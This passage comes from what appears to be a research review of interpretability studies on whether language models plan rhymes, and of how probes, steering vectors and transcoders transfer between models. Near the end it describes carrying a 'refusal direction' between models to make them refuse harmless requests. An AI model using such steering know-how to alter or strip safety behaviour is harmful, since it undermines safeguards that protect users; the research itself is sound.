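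The regeneration test can mistake a shared subject for a planned rhyme. A first line that ends in "light" may lead to a second line about the sun or the dark, where "bright" and "night" are likely last words even if the model hasn't planned a rhyme. Steering reduces this problem because the first line stays the same. But many "-ight" words have related meanings, so the steering vector may shift the subject as well as the sound.

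Steering at the cue word worked in every model, typically in the lower layers. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, where it worked in the middle layers and was slightly less effective than steering at the cue word.

### Probing and patching the line break

Ma and Rui first trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the last word of the second line, then tested them on another 200. If the line break holds special information about the rhyme, a probe there should do better than a probe on the first word of the second line. In Gemma 3, the largest gap in accuracy between the two grew from 0.11 in the 1B model to 0.38 in the 27B model. Qwen3 and Llama 3 models up to 8B showed no clear gap, but the largest model in each family did.

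In ordinary prose, a probe predicting the token eight positions ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. The rhyme in a couplet comes about eight tokens after the line break on average, so the couplet result is notable. However, attention may simply copy the cue word's sound to the line break, without any later token using that copy.

The patching test used five pairs of prompts that differed only in the cue word, such as "fright" and "fear", with 20 completions sampled per pair. Each prompt included the first three words of the second line, so the test could not show whether a plan affects how the line begins. The table shows how often the completion rhymed with the other prompt's cue word when all layers were patched at once.

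| Model | Patching the cue word | Patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| The other ten models | 1–87% | 0–7% |

Patching the cue word in every layer is almost the same as typing a different word into the prompt, so the middle column mostly shows how well each model rhymes. The right-hand column is more informative because a line break has no sound of its own, so any rhyme information there must have been moved there by the model. The probes were not enough on their own. They found extra rhyme information at Gemma-3-12B's line break, but patching there never changed the rhyme.

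Ma and Rui then patched Gemma-3-27B one layer at a time. Patching the cue word worked well in the early layers, but its effect dropped sharply around layer 30 of 62. Patching the line break became effective at about the same depth and redirected the rhyme in 63 per cent of completions at layer 33. They call this shift a handoff. Later tokens seem to get the rhyme mainly from the cue word in the early layers and from the line break in the later ones.

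Five prompt pairs are a small sample. At layer 33, the success rate ranged from 40 to 90 per cent between pairs, and the 95 per cent interval for the average is 48 to 78 per cent. But the same basic contrast appeared in a second comparison, which used steering vectors built from 100 training prompts for each of ten rhymes and tested on separate prompts. Steering at the line break in Gemma-3-27B produced the new rhyme 85 to 95 per cent of the time across layers 30 to 40, while in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B it had no clear effect.

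They also tested whether any large disturbance would have the same effect. Replacing the cue word's activation with zeros, or with an activation from an unrelated sentence about the weather, almost never produced the other prompt's rhyme. They report these two controls only for the cue word, in Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B. The best control for the line break comes from Gemma-3-27B, where patching the comma just before the break had almost no effect.

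### Five attention heads

Ma and Rui next looked for the attention heads that carry the rhyme to the line break in Gemma-3-27B. They ranked heads in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly the line break attends to the cue word. Patching any single head had no measurable effect, and patching the top three together had almost none. Patching the top five redirected 46 per cent of completions. Two of these heads are in layer 30 (heads 4 and 5) and three in layer 28 (heads 14, 15 and 29).

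This patch could also have carried over other differences between the two runs, so they isolated the route in two stages. They first ran the original prompt with only the cue word's activation replaced, and recorded the output of each of the five heads at the line break. They then inserted those outputs at the line break in a run of the untouched prompt. This redirected 57 per cent of completions, about 90 per cent of the effect of replacing the whole activation at the best layer. The same procedure had no effect with random heads or with heads chosen for their attention to the comma. The 90 per cent figure is quite uncertain because it comes from only five prompt pairs.

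Even in Gemma 3 27B, later tokens can apparently get the rhyme from either the cue word or the line break. Maar and colleagues blocked attention to one or both. The model still rhymed well when they blocked only one, but badly when they blocked both. Its lines set up the rhyme best when neither was blocked. Ma and Rui's patches show that when the two indicate different rhymes, the model usually uses the one from the line break.

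### Positions and heads that don't carry over

Anyone using a Gemma tool on Qwen3 or Llama 3 would first have to work out where to apply it. Ma and Rui show how each tokenizer splits the end of "a sudden sense of fright," before the next line begins. Position 0 is the token that contains the line break.

| Family | Position −2 | Position −1 | Position 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 and Llama 3 | of | fright | comma and line break together |
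| Gemma 3 | fright | comma | line break |

A tool that always edited position −1 would edit the cue word in Qwen3 but the comma in Gemma 3, and patching the comma does almost nothing. A researcher might then wrongly conclude that the cue word has no effect in Gemma. Differences in punctuation between prompts can cause the same error within one model. The example lines in *What's the plan?* don't end in a comma, so the cue word is at position −1 even in Gemma. Using that position in Gemma on Ma and Rui's prompts would miss the cue word.

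Tokenizers also split words differently. Maar and colleagues found that about 70 per cent of their rhyming words are single tokens in the Gemma families, compared with 51 per cent in Llama 3 and Qwen3. Gemma 2 splits "glare" into "g" and "lare", for example, so steering at the last token changes only part of the word. When Maar and colleagues kept only cue words that are single tokens in every model, the results hardly changed, so word splitting probably doesn't explain the differences between families. It can still cause measurement errors, though. Jacopin reports that his code measured the probability of "self" instead of "myself" because of a wrong assumption about Qwen3's tokenizer.

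Researchers can confuse token positions even when the tokenizer works as expected. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) originally reported that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B reproduced the planning site that Anthropic had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In all three models, the effect of steering peaked sharply at one token, but in Gemma and Llama that token was the last one before the rhyme, whereas in Claude it was the line break before the whole line. A correction added in July 2026 says that the line break has no causal effect on the rhyme in Gemma and Llama. The first version had called both positions "the planning site", which made the results look more alike than they were.

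The important heads also have different numbers in different models, even in two Gemma models that both respond to steering at the line break. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two important heads, head 3 in layer 30 and head 15 in layer 31. They steered the model at the line break, recorded these heads' outputs later in the second line, and inserted them into an unsteered run. This recovered 59 to 93 per cent of the steering effect on the next word in four example couplets. None of the five important heads in Gemma-3-27B has the same layer and number as either of these.

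The Gemma 2 heads carry the rhyme from the end of the first line to the words the model is writing, while the Gemma 3 heads carry it from the cue word to the line break. Each study examined only one of these steps, so each model may well have heads for the other step too. It is unknown whether other models rely on so few heads to carry the rhyme.

### What each study counts as a plan

Five studies have looked for plans in couplets and reached different verdicts.

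| Study | Models | Tool | Position | What counts as a plan | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude study | Claude 3.5 Haiku | cross-layer transcoder | line break | a future word's features shape the last word and the words before it | plans forward and backward |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | sparse autoencoders | any earlier token | a feature promotes a future word and affects the words before it | improvises, in one poem |
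| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | per-layer transcoders | end of the first line | a representation causes the rhyme and a context that suits it | larger models plan forward, but hardly backward |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B to 32B | steering vectors | cue word or line break | steering changes the rhyme, and the line makes that rhyme likely | all plan |
| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6B to 70B | probes and patching | mainly the line break | patching redirects the rhyme | only Gemma-3-27B has a planning site at the line break |

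Much of the disagreement is about the cue word. Any model that rhymes must use the cue word's sound, even one that doesn't choose a rhyme until it reaches the last word of the line. Changing the cue word's activation would change the rhyme in such a model too, so steering there can't distinguish planning from improvisation. The case for universal planning must therefore depend on the regeneration test and other evidence of preparation.

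Ma and Rui treat the cue word as part of the input that the model keeps using. Their written definition is less clear on this, because it counts any position where patching redirects the rhyme, which would include the cue word in most of their models. Unlike the rest, Gemma-3-27B moves the rhyme information to another token and uses it from there.

A model that prepares for a rhyme may not have chosen a word in advance. At the line break, it could represent only the sound "-ight" and choose between "night" and "light" later. When Maar and colleagues steered towards one of these two words at the line break, they changed its probability by at most 20 per cent in Gemma 2 9B and 50 per cent in Gemma 3 27B, a weaker effect than when they steered towards a rhyme. They suggest that planning for particular words may develop in larger models. The study of Claude tested for particular words, so a model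 could fail its test while still preparing for a sound.

Maar and colleagues also have evidence from a task without a cue word. They asked questions with answers such as "an elephant" or "a whale" and, at the end of each question, steered the model towards the other answer. In all 23 models, this shifted the choice between "a" and "an" towards the one that fits the new noun. The question doesn't contain the answer, so it is harder to explain the shift as the model rereading its input. But the steering may have changed how the model represented the question, and it produced the new noun much less often than a question with that answer did.

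### Differences between models and between tools

The results at the line break seem to reflect a real difference between models. Both groups found a strong effect in Gemma 3 27B and little or none in Qwen3 or Llama 3, and Ma and Rui found the same contrast with both patching and steering. Neither the choice of tool nor the definition of a plan can easily explain that contrast.

Size alone can't explain the disagreement either. Steering at the line break works in Gemma 2 9B, but patching there fails in the larger Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. Belonging to the Gemma family isn't enough, since Jacopin found that patching the line break in Gemma 2 2B had no effect on the rhyme. In that experiment, the activations from the two poems differed slightly at the line break, and patching sometimes affected the first word of the new line. The information was present, but the model didn't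 use it for the rhyme. Nobody has yet identified which aspect of Gemma's design or training produces the handoff.

Whether Gemma 2 2B appears to plan its rhymes depends on the test. Nainani and colleagues looked for a feature representing a particular future word, and found planning in some of the model's code but none in the one couplet they tested. Maar and colleagues tested many couplets and include the model among those that plan their rhymes, but their test requires only that the rhyme changes and that the line leads to it. Both results could be correct if the model prepares slightly for a sound and chooses the word at the end.

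Jacopin reports that six other methods, including steering vectors and activation patching, never produced the target rhyme in this model. For 20 groups of rhymes, steering vectors raised the probability of the target to less than 0.5 per cent. This seems to contradict the success of cue-word steering, although the prompts were different and the position or layer may have been too. In the corrected version of the paper, Jacopin no longer claims that transcoders are necessary, only that these six methods failed.

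Jacopin later tried the steering method from *What's the plan?* on three of the same models and raised a problem with using the same multiplier for each. The steering vector's length was 4.0 in Llama 3.2 1B, 11.5 in Llama 3.2 3B and 116.1 in Gemma 2 2B, so multiplying each by 1.5 adds very different amounts to the models' activations. This matters less if the models with longer vectors also have much larger activations, since each vector is a difference between averages of that model's activations. A fair comparison would report each vector's length relative to the activation it changes.

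However, his test is a poor check on the original result. He steered at the prompt's last token, about four-fifths of the way through the layers, and Llama 3.2 3B's rhyming rate fell from 60 to 30 per cent. Maar and colleagues had searched for the best layer and position, usually a lower layer and the cue word, and had counted how often the *new* rhyme appeared. A drop in rhyming shows that steering disturbed the model, but it is little evidence of whether steering could have redirected the rhyme.

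### Does Qwen3 prepare for its rhymes?

The most important remaining conflict is about backward planning in Qwen3. Maar and colleagues report that the earlier words in its lines lead up to the rhyme, as in every other model they tested. Hanna and Ameisen found little sign of this in Qwen3 models up to 14B parameters. Both groups changed the rhyme by intervening at the end of the first line, so where they intervened doesn't explain the disagreement.

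The two tests also used different conditions and baselines. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the steering before the model filled in the last word, then compared the result with chance. Hanna and Ameisen kept both in place and compared the steered line with the original one. In their test, the model could get the new rhyme directly from the steering, which may have hidden a small contribution from the words in the line. Maar and colleagues' test avoids this problem, but a line's subject could raise the test's score.

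The interventions may also have changed different things. A steering vector moves the whole activation, so it could include rhyme features that Hanna and Ameisen's rules missed, along with any meaning the rhyming words share.

Hanna and Ameisen did find some signs that steering affected the line. In the 8B and 14B models, steering changed the words before the rhyme earlier than ordinary random sampling did. They also turned the steering off and gave the models the steered lines without their last words. The models returned to the original rhyme about 60 per cent of the time, compared with nearly 100 per cent for the original lines. This might mean the new words suited the old rhyme less well. But the researchers had selected couplets the models originally rhymed correctly, which inflates the figure for the original lines.

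Both results could be right if Qwen3 prepares for its rhymes only weakly, enough to beat chance but too little to show up while steering is on. To check this, researchers could take steered and original lines from the same Qwen3 model, remove the first line and the steering from both, and compare how often each leads to the new rhyme. Ma and Rui's experiments can't settle this because they supplied the start of the second line and scored only its end.

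## Which parts of a tool are tied to one architecture?

The most successful rhyme experiment on Gemma-3-27B replaced the residual-stream vector at the line break at layer 33. To repeat it on another model, a researcher has to find the residual stream in the new model's code, choose a layer, and work out which token to edit. A tool built on particular attention heads or learned features depends on even more details of the original model.

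### Code, sizes, positions and heads

Researchers read and change activations through hooks, small functions that they attach to chosen points in a model's code. Developers name and arrange the components of their models differently, so a hook written for one model may have nothing to attach to in another. That mistake is easier to notice than a hook that returns a similar but different vector. For example, some models rescale each perceptron's output before adding it to the residual stream and others don't, so "the perceptron's output" can mean the vector before or after rescaling.

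A tool's exact access point can greatly affect its results. A perceptron turns its input into a long list of numbers, its neurons, then compresses the list into the vector it adds to the residual stream. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject. They needed about a hundredth as many parts when they read the neurons instead of the compressed output.

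A fitted probe or steering vector won't run on a model whose activation vectors have a different length. When the lengths match, the failure is harder to notice. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a release of sparse autoencoders, covers four models with vectors of length 2,048: Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3.5-2B, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. A probe trained on one of them would run on the other three without an error message, but its answers would probably be meaningless. Layer numbers don't carry over either, because the models have 28, 24, 48 and 40 layers respectively. A researcher could start at the same fraction of the depth but would still have to search from there, as *What's the plan?* did for each of its 23 models.

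Token positions depend on the tokenizer, so the same rhyme word may be one token before the line break in one model and two in another. Attention head numbers are arbitrary, like the channel numbers in the Sokoban networks. Both problems have the same solution, which is to describe the target by what it is or does ("the last word of the first line", "the heads that look back at the cue word") and find it again in each model.

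### Why a dictionary fits only one model

Learned dictionaries, the sets of features in sparse autoencoders and transcoders, are the hardest part to move. Written out, a transcoder with features *z*, which predicts a perceptron's output *h*′ from its input *h*, is

*z* = *f*(*A h* + *a*),  *h*′ ≈ *B z* + *b*

Each row of *A* is the input pattern that activates one feature, and each column of *B* is what that feature adds to the output. The function *f* sets most features to zero. Training fits *A*, *B*, *a* and *b* to the activations of one layer in one model, so the rows of *A* and the columns of *B* use that layer's coordinates. A sparse autoencoder has the same form, except that it reconstructs *h* itself.

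Even that one layer may have no single correct dictionary. Barez and colleagues explain that training can reliably recover the true features, if they exist, only when their directions are nearly perpendicular. In language models the directions probably aren't, so several different dictionaries may fit the activations about equally well.

The closest researchers come to reusing a dictionary is applying it to a fine-tuned version of the model it was trained on, as Nainani and colleagues did with Gemma. The sizes match and the weights are similar, but the dictionary may fit the fine-tuned model less well. All but one of the models in *Qwen-Scope* are base models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes new autoencoders for the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3, on the grounds that people are more likely to deploy those.

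Each dictionary also has its own rules for preparing the input. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma Scope releases and Llama Scope leave out the tokens that mark the start and end of a text, while OpenAI's autoencoders for GPT-2 require the user to centre and rescale each vector. The Qwen release filters out unusually large activations but doesn't specify the exact threshold. Applying one release's rules to another could distort the features before any analysis begins.

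### The same model with a different dictionary

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) tested whether larger dictionaries match more closely between training runs. On layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, they trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a feature as recurring if the other transcoder had a feature with similar input and output patterns (cosine similarity above 0.7 for both).

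| Features in each transcoder | Features that recur | Share of the dictionary | Share of all feature activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | about 30% | 29.6% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | about 8% | 20.4% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | about 2% | 13.7% |

The dictionary grew about thirtyfold, but the number of recurring features only a little more than doubled. Nearly half of the 22,000 recurring features closely match single neurons. In a similar transcoder with 262,000 features, many of the features that did not match a neuron had stayed fairly close to their random starting values.

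The 2 per cent figure probably makes the instability look worse than it is. Recurring features are active more often than the rest, and two runs may represent the same concept with features that fall short of the threshold. The experiment also covers only one layer, and a different type of transcoder had a substantial number of recurring features that did not match neurons. Still, Barez and colleagues report that frequent features with clear meanings tend to be stable while rare ones vary. A feature for a planned word such as "rabbit" is presumably rare, so a researcher who finds no such feature might still get one from the next training run.

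A feature can also fail to respond to a word it should cover. Barez and colleagues call this absorption, and describe a feature for words that start with "s" that does not respond to "short" because a separate feature for that word does part of its job. A feature for "-ight" rhymes might fail to respond to "night" in the same way, and a tool that relied on it would find the plan in only some poems.

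Rewording a prompt can have a similar effect. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied autoencoders that keep only the *k* highest-scoring features for each token. In GPT-2, rare features that were active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase 64.5 per cent of the time on average at *k* = 32, but 49.7 per cent at *k* = 128, even though the autoencoders reconstructed the activations better at higher *k*. Many rare features score just above the cutoff, so a small change in wording can push them below it. *Qwen-Scope* offers autoencoders with *k* = 50 and *k* = 100 for its dense models, so two researchers studying the same model could find different features active.

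The type of dictionary may change which mechanism a model appears to use. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests cross-layer transcoders on a toy network whose computation is known. The transcoders could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gave the same output, and common sparsity penalties encouraged this. The paper also gives preliminary evidence that per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes imply very different circuits for the same behaviour in real language models. Backward planning, such as Qwen3's circuit for "an accountant", is also a chain of several steps. The study of Claude used a cross-layer transcoder and the study of Qwen3 used per-layer ones, so some of the difference between their circuits could come from the tools.

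Dictionaries of the same type also don't work equally well at every model size. Shabalin and Piotrowski computed a replacement score, which is roughly the share of a circuit's influence on the output that passes through features rather than unexplained error. The transcoders Hanna released for Qwen3 had a median score of 0.49 on the 8B model and 0.40 on the 14B model. Hanna and Ameisen still found more planning in the larger model, so the transcoders are unlikely to have caused that trend, but they could have missed more of the 14B model's planning than of the 8B model's.

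### What dictionaries cost, and which models have them

Qwen3-8B has 36 layers and vectors of length 4,096. In its transcoders, with 163,840 features per layer, the matrices *A* and *B* together hold

2 × 4,096 × 163,840 × 36 ≈ 48 billion numbers,

about six times as many as the model they describe. Hanna and Ameisen recommend 3 terabytes of disk space for repeating their study. The computing needs are more modest, at about one day on an H200 processor.

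That day doesn't include training the dictionaries. A cross-layer transcoder takes especially large amounts of compute to train, because each feature has a separate output vector for its own layer and every later one. Training one with two million features for Gemma 2 2B takes an estimated 210 hours on a single H100 processor, or about nine days. For Gemma 2 9B with five million features, the estimate is about 3,800 hours. *What's the plan?* gives this compute requirement as one reason for using steering vectors instead.

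Most researchers therefore depend on dictionaries that others have released. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* compares five open collections, which make up the first five rows of the table. Not every collection has every type of dictionary for every model it covers.

| Release | Models | Largest model | Types of dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 | 27B | autoencoders and transcoders |
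| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 | 27B | autoencoders and transcoders |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 | 8B | autoencoders and transcoders |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | 27B dense, 35B mixture-of-experts | autoencoders on the residual stream |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | instruction-tuned Qwen3 | 8B | autoencoders |
| Hanna's transcoders | Qwen3 | 14B | per-layer transcoders |

Open cross-layer transcoders exist mainly for small models. Neuronpedia, a platform for sharing features, lists them for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B in its newsletter, *The Residual Stream*.

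Gemma Scope 2 has partly filled the gap that kept Hanna and Ameisen from comparing model families. It includes transcoders for Gemma 3 27B, one of which Shabalin and Piotrowski used, so researchers can now look for the features behind the rhyme information that this model moves to the line break. The natural comparison would be with Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B, which showed no such transfer, but no release in the table covers either model.

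### Circuits made from plain neurons

Arora and colleagues propose tracing circuits through the model's own neurons instead of a dictionary. Every model already has neurons, so they need no extra training and add no reconstruction error. Researchers had mostly avoided them because single neurons are hard to label.

The method gives each neuron a score for its effect on a chosen output. For verb agreement, the output measure *m* is the difference between the scores of the right and wrong verb forms, such as "are" and "is" after "The parents". The researchers hold the network's nonlinear steps fixed at their values for that input, so that a single backward pass shows how *m* would respond to a small change in each neuron. They multiply this response by the difference in the neuron's activation between "The parents" and "The parent". To check the highest-scoring neurons, they set all the others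 to their average values and calculate

faithfulness = (*m* with only the circuit − *m* with nothing) / (*m* with the full model − *m* with nothing),

where "nothing" means that every neuron is at its average. A value of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the model's preference. On Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons came close to this, roughly matching the performance of sparse autoencoder features.

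The researchers also repeated an experiment Anthropic had done on Claude with a cross-layer transcoder. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the method selected 257 neurons, from which the researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups as the features in Claude, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's activations altered the model's top answer for five of the six groups. For most of 50 such questions, changing one "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

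This is encouraging for comparing models, and Hanna and Ameisen mention neuron circuits as a possible way to do so. But neither verb agreement nor the Dallas question requires planning, and a planned word may be too specific for a single neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched for units that respond to particular two-word phrases. The best transcoder feature responded to the right phrase in 75.6 per cent of cases, while single neurons in dense models almost never did. Neurons may therefore be more useful for detecting that a model is about to name a capital than for detecting that it has planned the word "rabbit".

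Neuron circuits are also large. Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80 per cent faithfulness on verb agreement, and they say people need better ways to group and describe the neurons. The neuron labels also don't transfer between models. The "say a capital" neuron is number 8,079 in layer 23 of one Llama model, but that position doesn't identify a corresponding neuron in Qwen3.

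Neurons and transcoder features overlap more than people usually assume. In circuits that Shabalin and Piotrowski built with Hanna's transcoder for Qwen3-14B, over 60 per cent of the middle-layer features closely matched single neurons. Tracing circuits in one model using neurons and using transcoder features, then comparing the results, would help show which parts of a planning circuit depend on the transcoder's dictionary of features.

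### Designs that change what there is to read

The models in the rhyme studies are all fairly similar transformers. The same experiment can mean something different on another architecture, even if the code still runs.

**Grouped-query attention** changes the least. For each token, an attention head uses keys to select which tokens to attend to and values to determine what it copies from them. In this design, several heads share one set of keys and values. Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 all use it, and patching, steering and probing work on them. But heads in a group are not fully separate. Gemma-3-27B has 32 heads per layer and 16 sets of keys and values, so each pair of neighbouring heads shares a set. Four of the five heads that carry its rhyme to the line break form two of these pairs. If a researcher patches one head, the other head in the pair can still copy the original rhyme from the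 same values, which may partly explain why patching single heads had no effect.

**Mixture-of-experts models** replace each large perceptron with many small ones, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Barez and colleagues point out that patching an activation may change which experts later layers use. If the rhyme then changes, the patch may have carried a plan, or it may have sent the text through different experts. Repeating the experiment with the router's original choices held fixed could separate these effects.

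In a preliminary study, Shabalin and Piotrowski used 23 short prompts to examine neuron circuits in Gemma 4 26B-A4B. Each layer has one shared expert that processes every token and 128 other experts, from which the model chooses some for each token. One or two of the chosen experts usually accounted for most of the chosen experts' combined influence. In most layers, however, the shared expert had at least as much influence as all the chosen experts together. The researchers are unsure whether this reflects the model or a flaw in how they build circuits.

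They also trained transcoders on one layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. That layer has 131,584 neurons across its experts, and the transcoders' features matched only 25.6 per cent of them, or 44 per cent when training started from the neurons' own directions. They advise against using transcoders on mixture-of-experts models because a typical transcoder has only about two features for each neuron in such a layer. The mixture-of-experts design affects the residual stream less, so probes, steering vectors and autoencoders like those in Qwen-Scope may be easier to adapt.

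**State-space and other recurrent language models**, such as Mamba and RWKV, replace standard attention with a state that they update at every token. Barez and colleagues report that researchers have adapted steering vectors and some other tools to these models, with varying success. The patching test for rhymes would need a new interpretation. In a transformer, later tokens can look back at the cue word, so a change in the rhyme after patching only the line break is informative. In a purely recurrent model, information about the first line reaches later tokens only through the state, so replacing the entire state at the line break should change the rhyme in any model that can rhyme, whether or not it plans. In a hybrid, which has both attention and recurrent layers, a researcher would have to test both routes.

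**Looped networks** run the same layers several times, so identifying a planning site requires the pass number as well as the layer. The Sokoban agent DRC(3,3) keeps its information in one format from pass to pass, but a looped language model might not. Although the perceptron's weights are the same on every pass, its inputs may change enough that a transcoder trained on one pass predicts poorly on another.

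**Models that reason in hidden vectors** feed a vector back into the network where an ordinary model would write a token. Researchers can still probe and patch these vectors, but it is harder to know which ones to compare. In a couplet, they can compare two runs at the line break, but the fourth hidden step of one run may do a different job from the fourth hidden step of another. Tools that list the words a vector promotes may also work less well, since the model doesn't have to turn these vectors into words. These difficulties follow from the designs of looped and hidden-vector models, and experiments may show that some matter little in practice.

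### What shared software can solve

Common libraries mostly solve the problem of access points. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes TransformerLens, whose hooks let researchers store, change, remove or replace activations while a model runs. TransformerLens uses the same names for corresponding parts of different models, so researchers may only need to change the model name in their code to run a patching experiment on another model. Another library, nnsight, keeps the developer's original code and gives access to the components inside it. This makes it easier to use with unusual designs, but researchers may have to handle naming differences themselves.

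The main open library for feature circuits is *circuit-tracer*, which calculates the direct effects between features, draws the resulting graph and lets users test the graph by changing features. Anthropic's *open source circuit tracing* announced the library with examples from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. Lindsey and colleagues report that the library later gained support for Qwen3-4B and for cross-layer transcoders, and that the research group EleutherAI released a separate library, Attribute. *circuit-tracer* needs a model that already has transcoders. According to Neuronpedia, EleutherAI also has a library for training cross-layer transcoders with few processors, which may make it easier to produce them for models that lack them.

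A shared interface can't make two models' coordinates mean the same thing, find the heads that carry a rhyme, make a dictionary stable or choose which layer to study. The same line of code can fetch layer 10 from both Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, but that layer is more than a third of the way through the first model and only about a fifth of the way through the second. The researcher still has to test whether either layer holds a plan.

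## Can a tool be carried over by mapping one model's activations onto another's?

A linear map might translate one model's activations into another model's coordinates, which shared software can't do. If this worked for plans, a researcher could use a plan probe from one model on another without collecting new labelled examples.

### How the map works

Call the model that the tool comes from A, and the model it is going to B. A researcher runs both on the same prompts and records an activation *a* from A and an activation *b* from B for each prompt. The researcher then finds the matrix *M* and offset *d* that minimise

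Σ ‖*M a* + *d* − *b*‖² + λ‖*M*‖²

The first term is the squared error of the prediction. The second, the ridge penalty, keeps the entries of *M* small so that the map does not fit noise. The prompts need no labels, and the two models' vectors can have different lengths.

A steering vector *v* is a difference between activations, so the map's offset cancels and B's version is *M v*. A probe's score on model A is *w* · *a*, so to use the probe on B, the researcher has to fit a second map *N* from B back to A and apply the probe to *N b*. This is equivalent to an ordinary probe on B with weights *N*ᵀ*w*, since *w* · (*N b*) = (*N*ᵀ*w*) · *b*. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, call these two rules the steering law and the probe law.

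The choice of prompts matters a great deal. Suppose, for example, that each model's activation has only two numbers. In model A, the first number represents the topic and the second represents the coming rhyme. In model B, the order is reversed and the number for the rhyme is twice as large.

| Prompt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Question about science | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Question about history | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |
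| Couplet rhyming on "-ight" | (0, 1) | (2, 0) |
| Couplet rhyming on "-ing" | (0, −1) | (−2, 0) |

If the researcher fits *N* on the two questions alone, with a tiny penalty, it turns any activation (*x*, *y*) of B into (*y*, 0). A topic probe carried through this map works. But B's activation on the "-ight" couplet is (2, 0), which the map turns into (0, 0), so A's rhyme probe gives 0 instead of 1. The carried rhyme probe has weights (0, 0) and gives 0 for every input. The questions gave no information about how the two models' rhyme directions correspond, so the penalty set the unknown entries of *N* to zero. Once the researcher adds the two couplets to the fit, *N* turns (*x*, *y*) into (*y*, *x*/2), and the score for "-ight" is correct.

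### Three tools and 110 pairs of models

Armstrong and colleagues tested how much this matters in real models. They used 11 instruction-tuned models from five families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and Mistral), with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and carried tools between all 110 ordered pairs. They took each activation from the last token of a prompt, at a layer halfway or three-quarters of the way through the model.

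They carried three tools. The refusal direction is the average activation on harmful instructions minus the average on harmless ones, and adding it makes a model refuse harmless requests. The correctness direction scores the possible answers to a multiple-choice question. The sentiment probe separates positive from negative film reviews. For the first two, the researchers measured

recovery = (effect of carried tool − effect of no tool) / (effect of B's own tool − effect of no tool),

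so 100 per cent means that the carried tool works as well as the one built in B. The table gives recovery for refusal and for correctness on two question sets, ARC (school science) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). For sentiment it gives accuracy, where B's own probe averages 89.5 per cent. "Task prompts" are unlabelled prompts of the kind that the tool works on.

| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal | ARC | TruthfulQA | Sentiment accuracy |
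|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary questions and task prompts | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| Ordinary questions and similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| School maths problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| Control: random direction from A, ordinary questions | 0% | −149% | −3% | 47.5% |

A negative figure means the tool picked worse answers than B did without it. Random directions chosen directly in B also had almost no effect on refusal. These controls matter because, as Armstrong and colleagues note, an earlier study by Syed found that a mapped misalignment direction changed behaviour about as much as random directions did.

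For refusal, 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts were enough for an average recovery of 102 per cent, though the worst of 500 runs reached only 44 per cent. Model family and size made little difference once the map included task prompts. For example, the refusal direction from Llama-3.2-1B reached 101 per cent recovery on the 70-billion-parameter Llama. On ARC, however, the two smallest source models did worse.

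The ARC result also shows how closely the prompts used to fit the map must match the tool's inputs. The ordinary questions included 600 from ARC, yet recovery was only 16 per cent. The correctness direction is applied to a question followed by a possible answer, but the map was fitted on questions alone.

How much labelling is saved by carrying a tool over depends on the tool. Building a refusal direction in B from the same 32 prompts gave 97 per cent recovery, so carrying one over saved no labelling. For ARC, carrying the direction over saved labelling about 25 questions in B.

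### The coverage score

Armstrong and colleagues explain these results by how well the fitting prompts cover the tool. A's activations vary strongly along some directions and weakly along others. Let *s*ᵢ be the amount of variation along direction *i*, and *t*ᵢ the tool's component along it. Ridge regression keeps a share *s*ᵢ/(*s*ᵢ + λ) of each component, which gives the coverage score

*c* = √(Σ (*t*ᵢ *s*ᵢ/(*s*ᵢ + λ))²) / √(Σ *t*ᵢ²)

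The score is near 1 if the prompts vary strongly along the whole tool, and 0 if they don't vary along it at all.

Their theorem assumes that B's activations are a linear function of A's, *b* = *L a* plus an offset and random noise, on both the fitting prompts and the tool's own prompts. The angle θ between the carried tool and B's own tool (both averaged over the noise) then satisfies

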